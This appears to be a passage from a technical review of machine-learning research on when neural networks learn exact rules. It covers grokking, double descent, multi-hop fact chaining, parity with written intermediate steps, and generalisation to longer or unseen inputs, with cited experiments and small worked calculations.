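Huang and colleagues then predicted that a harder rule would need more data and so deepen the dip. With 3,000 examples of (a + b)² modulo 113, accuracy did fall to zero at width 24. In another experiment, they mixed 3,000 additions with thousands of subtractions that had random answers. Networks had to be about 1,570 times larger before they generalised on addition, which fits the idea that memorising uses capacity needed to learn the rule.

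This is the most convincing of the unifying proposals, because its prediction about exact rules could have failed. But the dip has a different cause from the peak in the regression. It occurs with perfect labels, and it extends from the size at which a network can memorise everything to the size at which the rule becomes more efficient, rather than occurring at a single threshold. The map also shows nothing like the translation models that got worse with more data. At width 32, accuracy rose from zero with 2,600 examples to middling with 3,000 and nearly perfect with 4,000.

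Huang and colleagues also inferred the critical size from final test accuracy instead of measuring weight norms, so some of the failures may only reflect too little training. They tested only algorithmic tasks, and Zhu and colleagues found that width had the opposite effect in experiments on film reviews.

### Storing data points before features

In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic observed that what a network stores changes as its training set grows. They trained a small network to compress each input into two numbers and reconstruct it from them. The inputs had 10,000 features, of which about ten were active at a time. With few examples, the network placed the training inputs evenly around a circle, and the features followed no visible pattern. With 5,000 examples or more, it placed five of the features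 at the corners of a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. Between these two ranges, test loss rose and then fell as the training set grew.

The labels were perfect, because the correct output was the input itself, but the bump still appeared. Henighan and colleagues attribute it to the information that is unavoidably lost when 10,000 features have to fit into two numbers, which is again a mismatch between task and model. Strong weight decay removed the bump.

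Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the work, tested what determines when networks switch from storing examples to representing features. The transition moved when he changed how often features occurred, but not when he changed the weight decay. Networks with two hidden numbers switched once the training set contained each feature about ten times. Like the critical dataset size, the transition does not depend on the strength of weight decay, but Jermyn's results suggest that coverage of the features matters more than how large the weights must be to store examples.

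The toy model shows the change from memorising to generalising, but it is a poor match for the sudden jump in accuracy on exact rules. Even with plenty of data, the network learns only five of the 10,000 features, which account for about a two-thousandth of a typical input, so it never comes close to solving its task. The height of the peak in test loss is also uncertain. Every input has squared length 1, so always outputting zero gives a loss of 1. The original networks peaked at about 1.01, but the loss in Jermyn's replication reached 5,000, and neither side found the cause of the difference.

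### Newer tests of a common cause

*A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) argues that grokking and double descent share a common structure, because the point where a grokking network reaches perfect training accuracy lines up with the start of the second descent. This is weak evidence, since the second descent tends to begin when a network has nearly fitted its training set, and the two points would therefore line up even if the later improvements had different causes.

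In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) studied the last layer, which turns features into answers, separately from the layers that produce the features. They tracked how cleanly the features separated inputs with different answers. On modular addition, rearrangements of five objects and three-bit parity, this separation improved gradually. Between 5% and 50% of the total improvement on test inputs came before test accuracy began to rise, while the last layer was still fitting mainly the training examples. This is consistent with Davies and colleagues' account, in which a better solution develops slowly in the background.

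In Chou and colleagues' example of double descent over training time, the training set contained wrong labels, and the features got worse while test accuracy fell. During the recovery, the wrong labels increasingly drove the updates to the last layer. When they removed the label noise, the double descent disappeared. Double descent and grokking both involve features and a last layer that change at different speeds, but in grokking the features improve while test accuracy is flat.

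## Rules that take several steps

Adding two numbers modulo 113 takes one operation. Many other rules apply one operation to the output of another, which mathematicians call composition. For example, finding the teacher of Jennifer's instructor takes two lookups in a table of facts. The first finds that her instructor is Robert, and the second finds Robert's teacher. Each lookup is called a hop, so this is a two-hop question.

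Such rules are hard to learn for a network that must answer at once, because a training example contains only the question and the final answer. Robert, the intermediate person, appears in neither, so a network that identifies him but gets his teacher wrong scores no better than one that identifies neither person. The number of possible chains also multiplies with each hop. If every person has 20 relations, there are 400 two-hop questions about Jennifer, 8,000 three-hop questions and 160,000 four-hop questions.

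### Following two, three or four links

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how the data threshold grows with the number of hops. They trained the smallest GPT-2 language model from random weights on facts about 500 invented people. The people were split into five groups of 100, and each of 20 relations linked a person to a random member of the next group. The training set contained all the individual facts, plus a random sample of k-hop questions with their answers. The test used other k-hop questions. Guessing would answer about 1% of them correctly.

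The table shows the smallest training set, among those tried, that gave a test accuracy above 80%. It includes a second dataset with 250 people and 10 relations.

| People | Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 or fewer | 50% |
| 500 | 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 500 | 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% |
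| 250 | 2 | 5,000 | 4,000 or fewer | 80% |
| 250 | 3 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 40% |
| 250 | 4 | 500,000 | 80,000 | 16% |

Accuracy rose sharply at the thresholds. On four-hop questions about 500 people, it was 6% with a million training questions and 100% with two million. Yao and colleagues say the number of training questions needed grows exponentially with the number of hops, and each extra hop did multiply it by roughly four to ten. But they tested only three numbers of hops, and only one training set size for two hops, so the exact factor is uncertain. Networks with barely enough data also learned later in training, which suggests that longer training might lower the thresholds somewhat.

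To find out why the number of training questions needed grows so fast, Yao and colleagues restricted the first two hops of the four-hop questions to a single relation each. The network then learned from only 20,000 questions. They attribute the growth to the number of combinations of relations, not the number of facts in a chain. The test does not fully separate the two, because a network can learn two fixed relations as a single lookup, which also shortens the chain.

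They also checked how the network reached its answers. They ran a second question whose chain passed through a different person at one hop, copied the activity of one layer from that question into the original, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. Changing the first person in the chain had the most effect in the first layer, changing the second had an effect mainly in the second and third layers, and changing later people had an effect in deeper layers. So the trained network does look up the facts one after another.

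### When the network already knows the parts

In *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024) found that a network that has learned every operation can still need many examples to learn to combine them. They trained a network of 150 million weights, built like Meta's LLaMA language models, from scratch on four tasks and their sub-tasks at the same time.

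In one task, the network is given a list of short words, some of which form a chain in which each word begins with the last two characters of the one before. For each word in the chain, the network has to write out the word to its right in the list. To get from one answer to the next, it has to step left to the chain word, find the next word in the chain and step right. Separate sub-tasks taught these operations by having the network copy a list, copy it in reverse and follow the links.

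The network learned every sub-task but needed about a million examples of the full task, roughly ten times as many as for all the sub-tasks combined. Leaving out the sub-tasks made little difference. The other three tasks, which included multiplying multi-digit numbers, also took more examples than relearning all their sub-tasks.

Thomm and colleagues suspect that the network learned each combination from scratch. The examples contained plenty of information, because a simple search program that had the sub-tasks as ready-made operations learned the full task from a single example. The network's solution may still have contained reusable parts, because a network trained only on the full task later needed less data to learn a sub-task.

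Labels for the intermediate results helped. Thomm and colleagues gave a smaller network two extra outputs partway through its layers and trained them to predict intermediate words. This network learned the linked-word task from 300,000 examples, while the larger network had scored 0% after training on that many. It still needed more examples than the sub-tasks did in total.

### Grokking on two-hop facts

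Two-hop questions can also produce grokking. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on random facts about 2,000 entities, 20 for each, and on some of the two-hop facts that follow from them. When the training set had 7.2 two-hop facts for each random fact, the network fitted it within about 14,000 steps, but by then its accuracy on new two-hop questions had not exceeded 9%. That accuracy approached 100% only after about 50 times as many steps.

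The delay shrank as the ratio of two-hop to single facts rose. At a ratio of 18, the network reached 97% accuracy on new questions before it had fully fitted the training set. When Wang and colleagues held the ratio at 9 and varied the number of entities, the delay, measured in passes through the data, hardly changed. They conclude that the distribution of the training data matters rather than its size, and present this as a correction to theories of a critical dataset size.

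The result is still compatible with the theory of Varma and colleagues. Their critical size is proportional to the resources the network needs to apply the rule, which are fixed for addition with a given modulus. Here, the network must store the single facts to apply the rule, so the resources needed grow with the number of facts and the critical size grows in proportion, which amounts to a critical ratio. Wang and colleagues' explanation also relies on efficiency. With F single facts and a ratio of r, memorising everything requires storing (1 + r) × F facts, whereas the circuit that chains facts stores at most 2F.

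The experiment also can't separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of the share of available two-hop facts in the training set. Each entity has 20 facts and 400 two-hop facts, and because Wang and colleagues set some single facts aside, the ratio could not exceed about 19. A ratio of 18 therefore covers about 95% of the available two-hop facts, and a ratio of 7.2 covers about 38%.

The circuit stores up to two copies of each fact because its lower layers look up the first hop and its upper layers look up the second. In the same experiment, Wang and colleagues kept 5% of the single facts out of every two-hop training example. The network learned these facts individually, but its accuracy on two-hop questions about them was still zero after two million steps, because nothing in training had placed them in the upper layers.

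Using the same weights in several layers would let both hops use one copy of each fact. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) tested such a network on new facts and reports that its learned circuit still did not generalise as expected. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) applies the ratio to real-world knowledge and argues that a network never learns to chain a relation without enough multi-hop facts about it.

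### What depth buys

Depth limits how many operations a network can carry out in sequence. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) calculate how much too little depth hinders a network. Adding k numbers modulo p is one case of their task, and combining k rearrangements of a set of objects is another. A network with a single hidden layer has to combine all k inputs at once.

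For two inputs this is cheap. Gromov's network multiplied two quantities by squaring sums, which works because

(a + b)² − (a − b)² = 4ab.

A product of k quantities takes a similar sum of kth powers, with one power for each of the 2^k ways to assign plus and minus signs. To add k numbers modulo p, Marchetti and colleagues' construction needs (k + 1) × 2^(k−1) × p/2 neurons, with p/2 rounded down. They prove that exponential growth is unavoidable in general, and the pattern in 2,205 training runs was consistent with the formula. For addition modulo 10, it gives:

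| Numbers added | Neurons in one hidden layer |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30 |
| 4 | 200 |
| 8 | 5,760 |
| 16 | 2.8 million |

A deeper network can add the numbers in pairs. For 16 numbers, four hidden layers of 240, 120, 60 and 30 neurons are enough. The first layer produces eight sums, the second produces four, and so on. A recurrent network, which reads one number at a time and reuses the same weights, needs only 30 neurons and 15 additions.

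These deep solutions exist, but Marchetti and colleagues do not prove that training finds them. Their trained recurrent networks developed a similar structure, which is partial evidence that training can find them. The analysis also assumes training on every possible sequence, so it covers how large a network must be but not how much data it needs.

Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, show how much these two requirements can differ. In their task, the input lists k rearrangements of N symbols. The network has to follow one symbol through all of them, applying a fixed hidden rearrangement before each. A transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can represent the rule, because each layer after the first can join two chains into one twice as long, so five layers are enough for k = 16. But if every training example has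 the full length k, the number of queries or the precision required by any learner restricted to statistical queries grows exponentially with k. With the usual link between precision and data, such a learner needs exponentially many examples or exponentially long training.

Yao and colleagues prove that if a network's width and numerical precision stay fixed, its depth must grow in proportion to k in the worst case. This is compatible with the five-layer solution of Wang, Nichani and colleagues, whose network gets wider as k grows. The bound is also very loose. For a network with 768 hidden units, 12 attention heads and 16-bit numbers, it requires only one layer for every 1.2 million hops, so it does not explain the layer-by-layer lookup in a network answering four-hop questions.

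### Turning a parity into a chain of two-bit rules

Gradient training struggles with a parity of many bits because no smaller group of bits correlates with the answer. Including the intermediate steps in the training examples removes this obstacle. Suppose the rule is the parity of bits 1, 4, 6 and 7, and the input is 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 1. The relevant bits are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the answer is 1. If the training examples also show the running parity after each relevant bit, the network learns to write 1, 0, 1, 1 and can use each value to produce the next.

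Each new value is the parity of two bits, the previous value and one input bit. The new value equals that input bit if the previous value is 0, and is the opposite if the previous value is 1. Once the network takes the previous value into account, that input bit correlates perfectly with the new value, and the other input bits do not correlate with it.

The search also becomes much smaller. There are about 1.8 billion billion ways to choose 32 bits out of 64. If the network instead builds the parity from 31 two-bit parities, each step has at most 4,371 possible pairs, drawn from the input bits and earlier results. With the labels, the network can learn each step separately, so the possibilities add up instead of multiplying.

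Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, gave the first proof that such labels let a neural network learn a problem it could not learn without them. With these labels, a recurrent network can learn the parity of half the input bits from a number of examples that grows polynomially with input length. They extended this result to every rule that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, by treating each logic gate in the calculation as a step. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can learn some of these rules without the labels.

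They also trained a transformer the size of BERT-base, an early Google language model. It easily learned the parity of 16 out of 32 bits with written steps, but without them it had learned nothing about the rule after more than two million training steps.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024) prove in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* that a small one-layer transformer can represent a parity of k out of n bits without written steps. But learning it that way in a fixed number of passes through the data takes a number of examples exponential in k. With written steps, a number roughly proportional to n is enough. The proof covers only very long inputs, so their experiments are a better guide to ordinary sizes.

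In those experiments, a one-layer transformer was trained on fresh 100-bit examples. Without written steps, it failed to learn parities of four or more bits within ten million examples. With written steps, it learned parities of 20 to 100 bits, and the number of examples it needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of relevant bits.

Repeating a small training set also helped networks trained without written steps. On a parity of 6 out of 20 bits, most of the transformers that Wen and colleagues tried reached perfect test accuracy after up to 1,000 passes over 10,000 examples, about 1% of the possible inputs. With written steps, five passes were enough. One network that learned the rule from 50,000 examples failed to learn it from a million. Its training loss stayed high in the failed run, so the cause was not overfitting.

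### Mistakes along the chain

Written steps bring a new problem, because one wrong step spoils everything that depends on it. If each of 31 two-bit parities goes wrong independently with probability e, the final answer is right with probability

(1 + (1 − 2e)³¹) / 2.

The final answer is correct 97% of the time if e is 0.1%, 77% if e is 1% and 52% if e is 5%. Its accuracy therefore shows almost no progress until every step is reliable.

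Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, trained one-layer transformers on 100,000 examples of a parity of 32 out of 64 bits. A network trained only on the final answer learned nothing. A second network, which had labels for every step but worked from its own earlier steps during training, improved on the steps but not on the final answer. The network succeeded when training supplied the correct earlier steps, a method known as teacher forcing. They prove that, with teacher forcing, a single weight update is enough if the number of examples grows somewhat faster than the square of the input length.

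Another version succeeded without teacher forcing. It blocked each level of the calculation until the level below gave informative results, so the network learned the levels one at a time.

All these methods require someone to supply the steps. For a secret parity, writing down the steps requires knowing which bits matter, so the labels reveal most of the answer. This matters less in school mathematics, where worked solutions are common. Wen and colleagues found that the language model Qwen2-7B concentrated its attention on fewer words when given school mathematics problems with worked solutions than with final answers alone. This is indirect evidence that each step in a real solution also depends on only a few earlier ones.

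### Short chains first

A curriculum that moves from easy to hard examples needs no labels for the intermediate steps of a question. It has much the same effect as the smaller terms of a rule with the staircase property. When Yao and colleagues trained a network on two-hop questions first, then added three-hop and finally four-hop ones, it needed 100,000 four-hop questions instead of two million. For three hops, the number fell from 200,000 to 40,000. These figures exclude the shorter questions, whose number stayed fixed. The network developed the lookup for the first hop early and built the later ones on it.

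Wang, Nichani and colleagues prove a similar benefit for their task. If training starts with short chains and doubles their length at each stage, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with k and N. Each stage can use the layers trained in earlier stages.

They prove the same for training on all these lengths at once, so mixed data can be enough. But the theorem concerns a simplified transformer without the usual fully connected layers, and a polynomial number of examples can still be very large. Yao and colleagues found that mixing short questions with long ones from the start brought only modest gains, which suggests that the order of the examples matters in ordinary training.

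### Language models with and without written steps

Large language models have already learned many facts and operations, so the thresholds of small networks do not apply to them directly. But they also benefit from writing out steps. Wies and colleagues cite an experiment by Nye and colleagues in which a language model trained to write out intermediate calculations added eight-digit numbers with more than 99% accuracy, compared with about 35% without those steps.

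Multiplication is harder to do in one step, because a digit near the middle of the product depends on nearly all the digits of both numbers. It became a standard example of the limits of language models after Dziri and colleagues found in *Faith and Fate* (2023) that models did poorly on multiplications larger than those they had trained on. Thomm and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 and Gemini on multiplication and three other tasks, and reported that both were unreliable on all four, even with worked examples in the prompt. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

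Facts that a model has only just learned are especially hard to chain without written steps. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers taught invented facts to Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models could combine two of these facts when they wrote out their reasoning, but not when they had to answer immediately. They sometimes succeeded without written steps if one of the two facts was real. Wang, Yue and colleagues' finding about upper layers may explain this, because a real fact has probably appeared in many contexts during training, including some where it came second in a chain.

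Newer models do better on multi-step questions about facts they already know. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tested models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, and required an immediate answer. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7% correctly, and did better than the later Opus 4.5. For both Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4, the three-hop score is close to the square of the two-hop score, as expected if every hop after the first had about the same chance of success.

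These scores measure what a model can do in a single pass through its layers. In normal use, a model can write down Tesla's age before looking up the element, which turns the question into two lookups. It can also multiply two numbers by running a program, in which case a correct product shows that it can use the tool, not that its weights contain a circuit for multiplication.

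## Inputs of a kind missing from the training set

Most of the tests so far drew their questions from the same source as the training examples. A network that passes such a test may have learned the rule, or it may compute a different function that agrees with the rule wherever training data was plentiful. If two functions give the same answer on every input the source can produce, they have the same training loss however many examples there are. Distinguishing them requires inputs the source cannot produce, as in the holdout shift that reduced image networks to 0% accuracy on pointer value retrieval.

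### A bit that never changes

The pointer task with one bit fixed at +1 in training had this problem. A simpler case is the rule x₁x₂ with x₂ always +1 in training. Then x₁x₂ always equals x₁, and so does every mixture

(1 − a)x₁ + a x₁x₂,

whatever the value of a. When x₂ is −1, the right answer is −x₁, but the mixture gives (1 − 2a)x₁. Its sign is right only if a is above ½. A network that has learned plain x₁, which means a = 0, is wrong on every one of these inputs.

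*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) examined which of the possible fits training produces. Several kinds of network came close to the lowest-degree fit, which is x₁ in this example. More exactly, the fit they approached puts as little weight as possible on the highest-degree terms, then on the next highest, and so on.

The same thing happens when only a combination is missing. If x₁ and x₂ are never both −1 in training, then (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is always zero, so x₁x₂ equals x₁ + x₂ − 1. On the missing combination the right answer is 1, but this simpler formula gives −3. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer to compute x₁x₂ from inputs with 13 irrelevant bits added. The training set contained all 24,576 inputs without the missing combination, so there were no more examples of the same kind to add. The transformer still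 learned a function very close to x₁ + x₂ − 1.

They proved that this happens in a model with fixed random features, as in the kernel regime. With d input bits, a product of k bits makes up only a small part of each random feature, and reproducing that product takes output weights whose squares add up to at least the order of dᵏ. Gradient descent from zero finds the exact fit with the smallest such sum, so it uses a shorter product wherever one fits equally well. The proof requires that the rule depend on a fixed number of bits while the number of irrelevant bits and the number of features grow without limit. It also requires a condition on the activation function, which turns a unit's weighted sum into its output. If each unit squares its weighted sum, for instance, reproducing a single bit takes output weights as large as reproducing a pair does, and the model doesn't favor single bits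 over pairs.

Low-degree fits can also help a network learn. Abbe and colleagues trained an MLP on the parity of 30 bits, starting with inputs that contained at most one −1 and gradually allowing more. The network learned the parity, whereas ordinary training failed even with 100,000 examples. The low-degree fit at each stage supplied terms that the network could build on in the next, as in a rule with the staircase property.

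### Exceptions to the low-degree preference

The preference for the low-degree fit is weaker in some networks. MLPs with four hidden layers learned a mixture of that fit and the true rule, and large learning rates could increase the true rule's share. On a parity of four bits with one bit held at +1, a transformer almost recovered the true rule when the input contained only those four bits, but it learned the low-degree fit instead when a few irrelevant bits were added.

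The position of the bits can also matter. Abbe and colleagues tested transformers in which each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, as in most language models. They removed the position encodings, the vectors that mark where each symbol stands, and trained the networks on rules like x₁x₂ with the two bits in various places among 16. In six of eight arrangements, a was 0.15 or less. In the other two it was 0.47, slightly below the point where a network's answers on the missing inputs become right, and 0.55, slightly above it. With position encodings, a never exceeded 0.17.

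*On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe, 2024) shows that the preference for the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the training data can fail when inputs take more than two values. In one example, the correct output is always 1, and the first input, x₁, is also always 1 in training. The lowest-degree fit is the constant 1, but a random-feature model learns 0.4x₁ + 0.6, which gives 0.2 when x₁ is −1. Transformers trained on integer inputs sometimes learned the lowest-degree fit and sometimes a higher-degree one. For random-feature models, encoding the inputs as points on a circle restored the preference.

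A network's behaviour on kinds of input missing from its training set depends on its design and on how the inputs are encoded, even when the training set is otherwise complete. For yes-or-no inputs with many irrelevant bits, a reasonable first guess is that the network learns the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the training data.

### Training on short inputs, testing on long ones

Length generalisation means giving right answers on inputs longer than any in the training set. Ito and colleagues point out that researchers use the term for two different tests. For addition, one test uses two longer numbers, which keeps the operation the same, and the other uses more numbers, which requires more steps.

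Abbe and colleagues study the parity of a fixed number of bits, which is the product of the bits when each is +1 or −1. They define an input's length as its number of −1s, since a +1 leaves the product unchanged. If every training input has length at most r, a polynomial of degree r or lower fits the parity on all of them. With 15 bits and r = 10, their theorem implies that the lowest-degree fit has an average squared error above a million over all possible inputs, compared with 1 for always outputting zero. The MLP they trained on this task moved towards such fits. When its training inputs were shorter, it learned less of the full parity and more of the low-degree terms.

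Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, trained transformers from scratch on seven tasks, with fresh examples at every step so that data could not run out:

| Task | Longest training input | Test length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | 50 | 100 | Nearly perfect |
| Find the most frequent of 52 symbols | 10 | 60 | Median accuracy 50% |
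| Copy symbols that never repeat | 40 | 50 | Perfect |
| Sort numbers | 35 | 50 | Strong |
| Copy a string of two symbols | Various | 50 | Fails |
| Addition | Various | 5 or more longer | Chance |
| Parity | Various | 5 or more longer | Chance |

Position encodings cause some of the failures. If a position never holds a symbol during training, its learned encoding stays at a random starting value. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by shifting the examples to different positions in the input. A harder problem remained, because a network adding two numbers has to work out which digits line up, and encodings that let it do this for 20-digit numbers may not work for 50-digit ones. Copying a string made up of only two distinct symbols is difficult for the same reason. If no symbol in the string repeats, the network doesn't need to calculate positions, because it can find the symbol it has just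 written in the original string and output the one that follows.

Transformers fail at parity on inputs longer than those in training because computing a running parity takes one step per bit, while a transformer's depth is fixed. The network could instead count all the ones at once and check whether the total is odd, but longer inputs produce totals that were not in the training set.

### Short programs for transformers

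Zhou and colleagues proposed that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. RASP-L is a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. It has no loops and uses only small integers. A program can compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but cannot otherwise calculate with positions. The conjecture also requires training data varied enough to rule out shorter programs that fail on longer inputs.

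The four tasks that worked have short RASP-L programs, and Zhou and colleagues could not write any for the other three. They changed the format of the hard tasks to make short programs possible. For addition, they put a matching marker before each pair of aligned digits. They also had the network write the last digit of the answer first, so that each carry was available when needed. Most networks trained on more than 40 digits could then add 50-digit numbers, even with the longest possible carries. For parity, they had the network write out the running result, and most networks trained on more than 35 bits succeeded on 50.

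Later evidence is less favourable. *Beyond Memorization* (2025), a master's thesis, tested the idea on hundreds of generated tasks instead of a few chosen by hand. It found that transformers did not generalise to longer inputs, although every task had a short RASP-L program. Some networks' only error was failing to stop writing at the right point. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) suggests that a short program might not be enough because a large network with random weights mixes many calculations together, so training may not find the simple one. The existence of a short program therefore seems more useful for explaining failures than for guaranteeing success.

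Program length and degree can also give different predictions. Zhou and colleagues found that a transformer did not learn the lowest-degree fit on an AND of all input bits. Abbe and colleagues reply that this is a borderline case, because the input contains no irrelevant bits.

### How long the training inputs must be

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner. This learner chooses the simplest transformer that matches the rule on all inputs up to length n/2, with a penalty on attention between distant positions. If the rule has a program in C-RASP, a related language based on counting, the learner is right on all inputs up to length n once n exceeds some threshold, which the theorem does not specify.

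*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) gave the first bounds on this length for transformers, for networks of one or two layers. It shows that for any long input there is a shorter one on which the learned network and the correct network each behave almost as they do on the long one, for instance because the two inputs contain the same proportions of each symbol. So if the two networks agree on all short inputs, they nearly agree on long ones. The length required grows with the size of the weights and, in the one-layer case, also with the number of different symbols.

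*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length for C-RASP programs in general, even for those that correspond to only two transformer layers. The proof turns any polynomial equation into a program that accepts some string if and only if the equation has a solution in whole numbers. If a sufficient length were computable, checking all strings up to that length would show whether the program accepts anything, and so whether the equation has a solution. Work on Hilbert's tenth problem showed that no algorithm can decide this for every equation. For transformers with fixed numerical precision, a computable bound exists. It grows exponentially with the size of the program, and in the worst case the training set needs strings that long.

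Even when C-RASP can express a rule, which means that networks should eventually generalise on it, they can fail to do so in practice. In experiments, this happens with the rule that a string must contain an even number of a's, but no more than 50. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, explain the failure by the number of training strings needed. If the limit is k instead of 50, their upper bound on that number grows exponentially with k. For the rule "more than k a's", the bound grows only polynomially, and they report that networks generalise much better. An upper bound cannot prove that the first rule needs so much data, but it removes the apparent contradiction between the theorem and the experiments.

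### Networks that can take more steps

Recurrent networks, unlike ordinary transformers, take more steps on longer inputs. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (ICLR 2025), Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues compared two recurrent networks with a transformer on deciding whether a string belongs to a formal language, which is a set of strings defined by an exact rule. They used 18 languages and made many of the incorrect strings by slightly altering correct ones, so that the networks could not rely on obvious differences.

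The networks generalised perfectly to longer strings only on majority and on regular languages. A regular language is one that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise in one reading. Parity is regular because two states, odd and even, are enough. The transformer generalised perfectly on fewer languages than either recurrent network. Extra training signals, such as predicting the next symbol, sometimes helped, but none helped in every case.

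An earlier experiment varied the number of steps independently of the length of the input. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained a network that applies the same block of layers repeatedly to the whole input. They trained it on 50,000 mazes of 9 by 9 squares, with 20 repetitions. On a set of 13 by 13 mazes, it solved about half with 20 repetitions and over 70% with 25. They also trained such networks to output the running parity of 32-bit strings. On 40-bit strings, these networks got at most about 35% of the strings entirely right with 9 to 11 repetitions, but over 90% with more. One network computed the early bits of the output first, then the later ones in order.

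Transformers can repeat layers too. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) matched the number of repetitions to the problem's difficulty, and improved generalisation to longer inputs on copying, parity and addition without supplying the intermediate steps. Izzo and colleagues list other changes that have helped since the early failures, including position encodings designed for longer inputs, written intermediate steps and modified attention. These methods weaken the case that transformers cannot generalise to longer inputs, although success still varies by task.

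### Which variety helps

Yang and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which language models with 50 million to 3 billion weights learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones. Generalising to 60 digits was possible after training on 30, and training on more examples of the same kind beyond a certain number made little difference.

The mix of lengths in the training set matters as well as the maximum length. When every training example of the counting task had the same length, Zhou and colleagues saw no generalisation. Examples ranging from length 1 to the maximum rule out shortcuts that work at only one length.

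Rare cases may also need deliberate sampling. When two numbers are added, a column passes on a carry it receives only if its two digits sum to exactly 9, which happens in one random column out of ten. A given run of ten columns passes on a carry in only one random sum in ten billion, so collecting more random sums hardly helps. Zhou and colleagues instead chose the length of the carry first and then drew a sum that contained it. Transformers that wrote the answer in the usual order had failed to add longer numbers with long carries after training on random sums, but they could do so with this change and markers on the digits.

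Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, calculate how the number of training strings trades off against their length. One of their tasks is to decide whether a string contains every letter of a 15-letter alphabet. A random string of 15 letters contains them all about three times in a million, so the answer is almost always "no". A random string of 50 letters contains them all about 60% of the time. Henry and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on such strings, tested them on strings five times as long, and found that using longer training strings could greatly reduce the number needed.

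Their theorem follows two networks, the learned one and the correct one, as they read the same string. The comparison between them passes through at most C stages and never returns to an earlier one. With an alphabet of s letters, each random letter moves it to the next stage with probability at least 1/s, until no further change is possible. For N training strings of length up to K, the error on longer strings is at most

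constant / (N × A),

where A is the probability of at least C successes in K independent trials that each succeed with probability 1/s.

With two letters and C = 10, A is zero for K below 10, so the theorem gives no guarantee no matter how many strings there are. A is 1/1,024 at K = 10 and 0.59 at K = 20, so doubling the length from 10 to 20 lowers the bound as much as having about 600 times as many strings. At K = 30, A is 0.98, so beyond that length only more strings can lower the bound much further.

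The theorem covers transformers without position encodings and learners that fit the training set perfectly, and it does not model gradient descent. Its constants are too large to give realistic figures for a particular network. In their experiments, however, Henry and colleagues used ordinary gradient training and found the same pattern, in which lengthening short training strings helped a lot at first and then progressively less.

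## How sharp the jumps are

Power and colleagues plotted their million-step division run on a logarithmic axis, where each evenly spaced mark stands for ten times as many training steps as the one before. Test accuracy stays flat for most of the plot and rises steeply in the last interval, between 100,000 and a million steps. On an ordinary axis, the flat stretch would fill only the first tenth of the plot and the climb would fill the rest.

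### What a logarithmic axis hides

A linear rise in accuracy can look like a sudden jump when the number of training examples is plotted on a logarithmic axis. Suppose accuracy is proportional to the number of examples and reaches 100% at a million. It is then 0.1% at 1,000 examples, 1% at 10,000 and 10% at 100,000. The logarithmic axis spaces these points evenly, so the curve looks flat until the last step. Mind Matters' *A Graph Can Tell a Story* (2023) raised this objection to plots of language models' accuracy against their size.

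A logarithmic axis still makes sense when training sets range from a hundred examples to 50 million. A jump can be described independently of the axis by how many times larger the training set must be to take accuracy from near chance to nearly perfect. For the four-hop questions of Yao and colleagues, that factor is at most two. For the straight line, going from 10% to 90% takes nine times as much data. An experimenter who tests only powers of ten may be unable to distinguish a factor of two from a factor of nine.

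### Scoring whole answers

All-or-nothing scoring also makes progress look sudden. If a network has to get every digit of a ten-digit answer right, and its errors are independent, its score is its accuracy per digit raised to the tenth power:

| Accuracy per digit | Ten-digit answers entirely right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

In some tests of longer inputs, counting only fully correct answers can make an improvement look sharper. When Schwarzschild and colleagues gave their networks more repetitions, the share of 40-bit strings with every bit right rose from at most 35% to over 90%. If errors in different bits were independent, accuracy per bit would only need to rise from 97.4% to 99.7% to produce that change.

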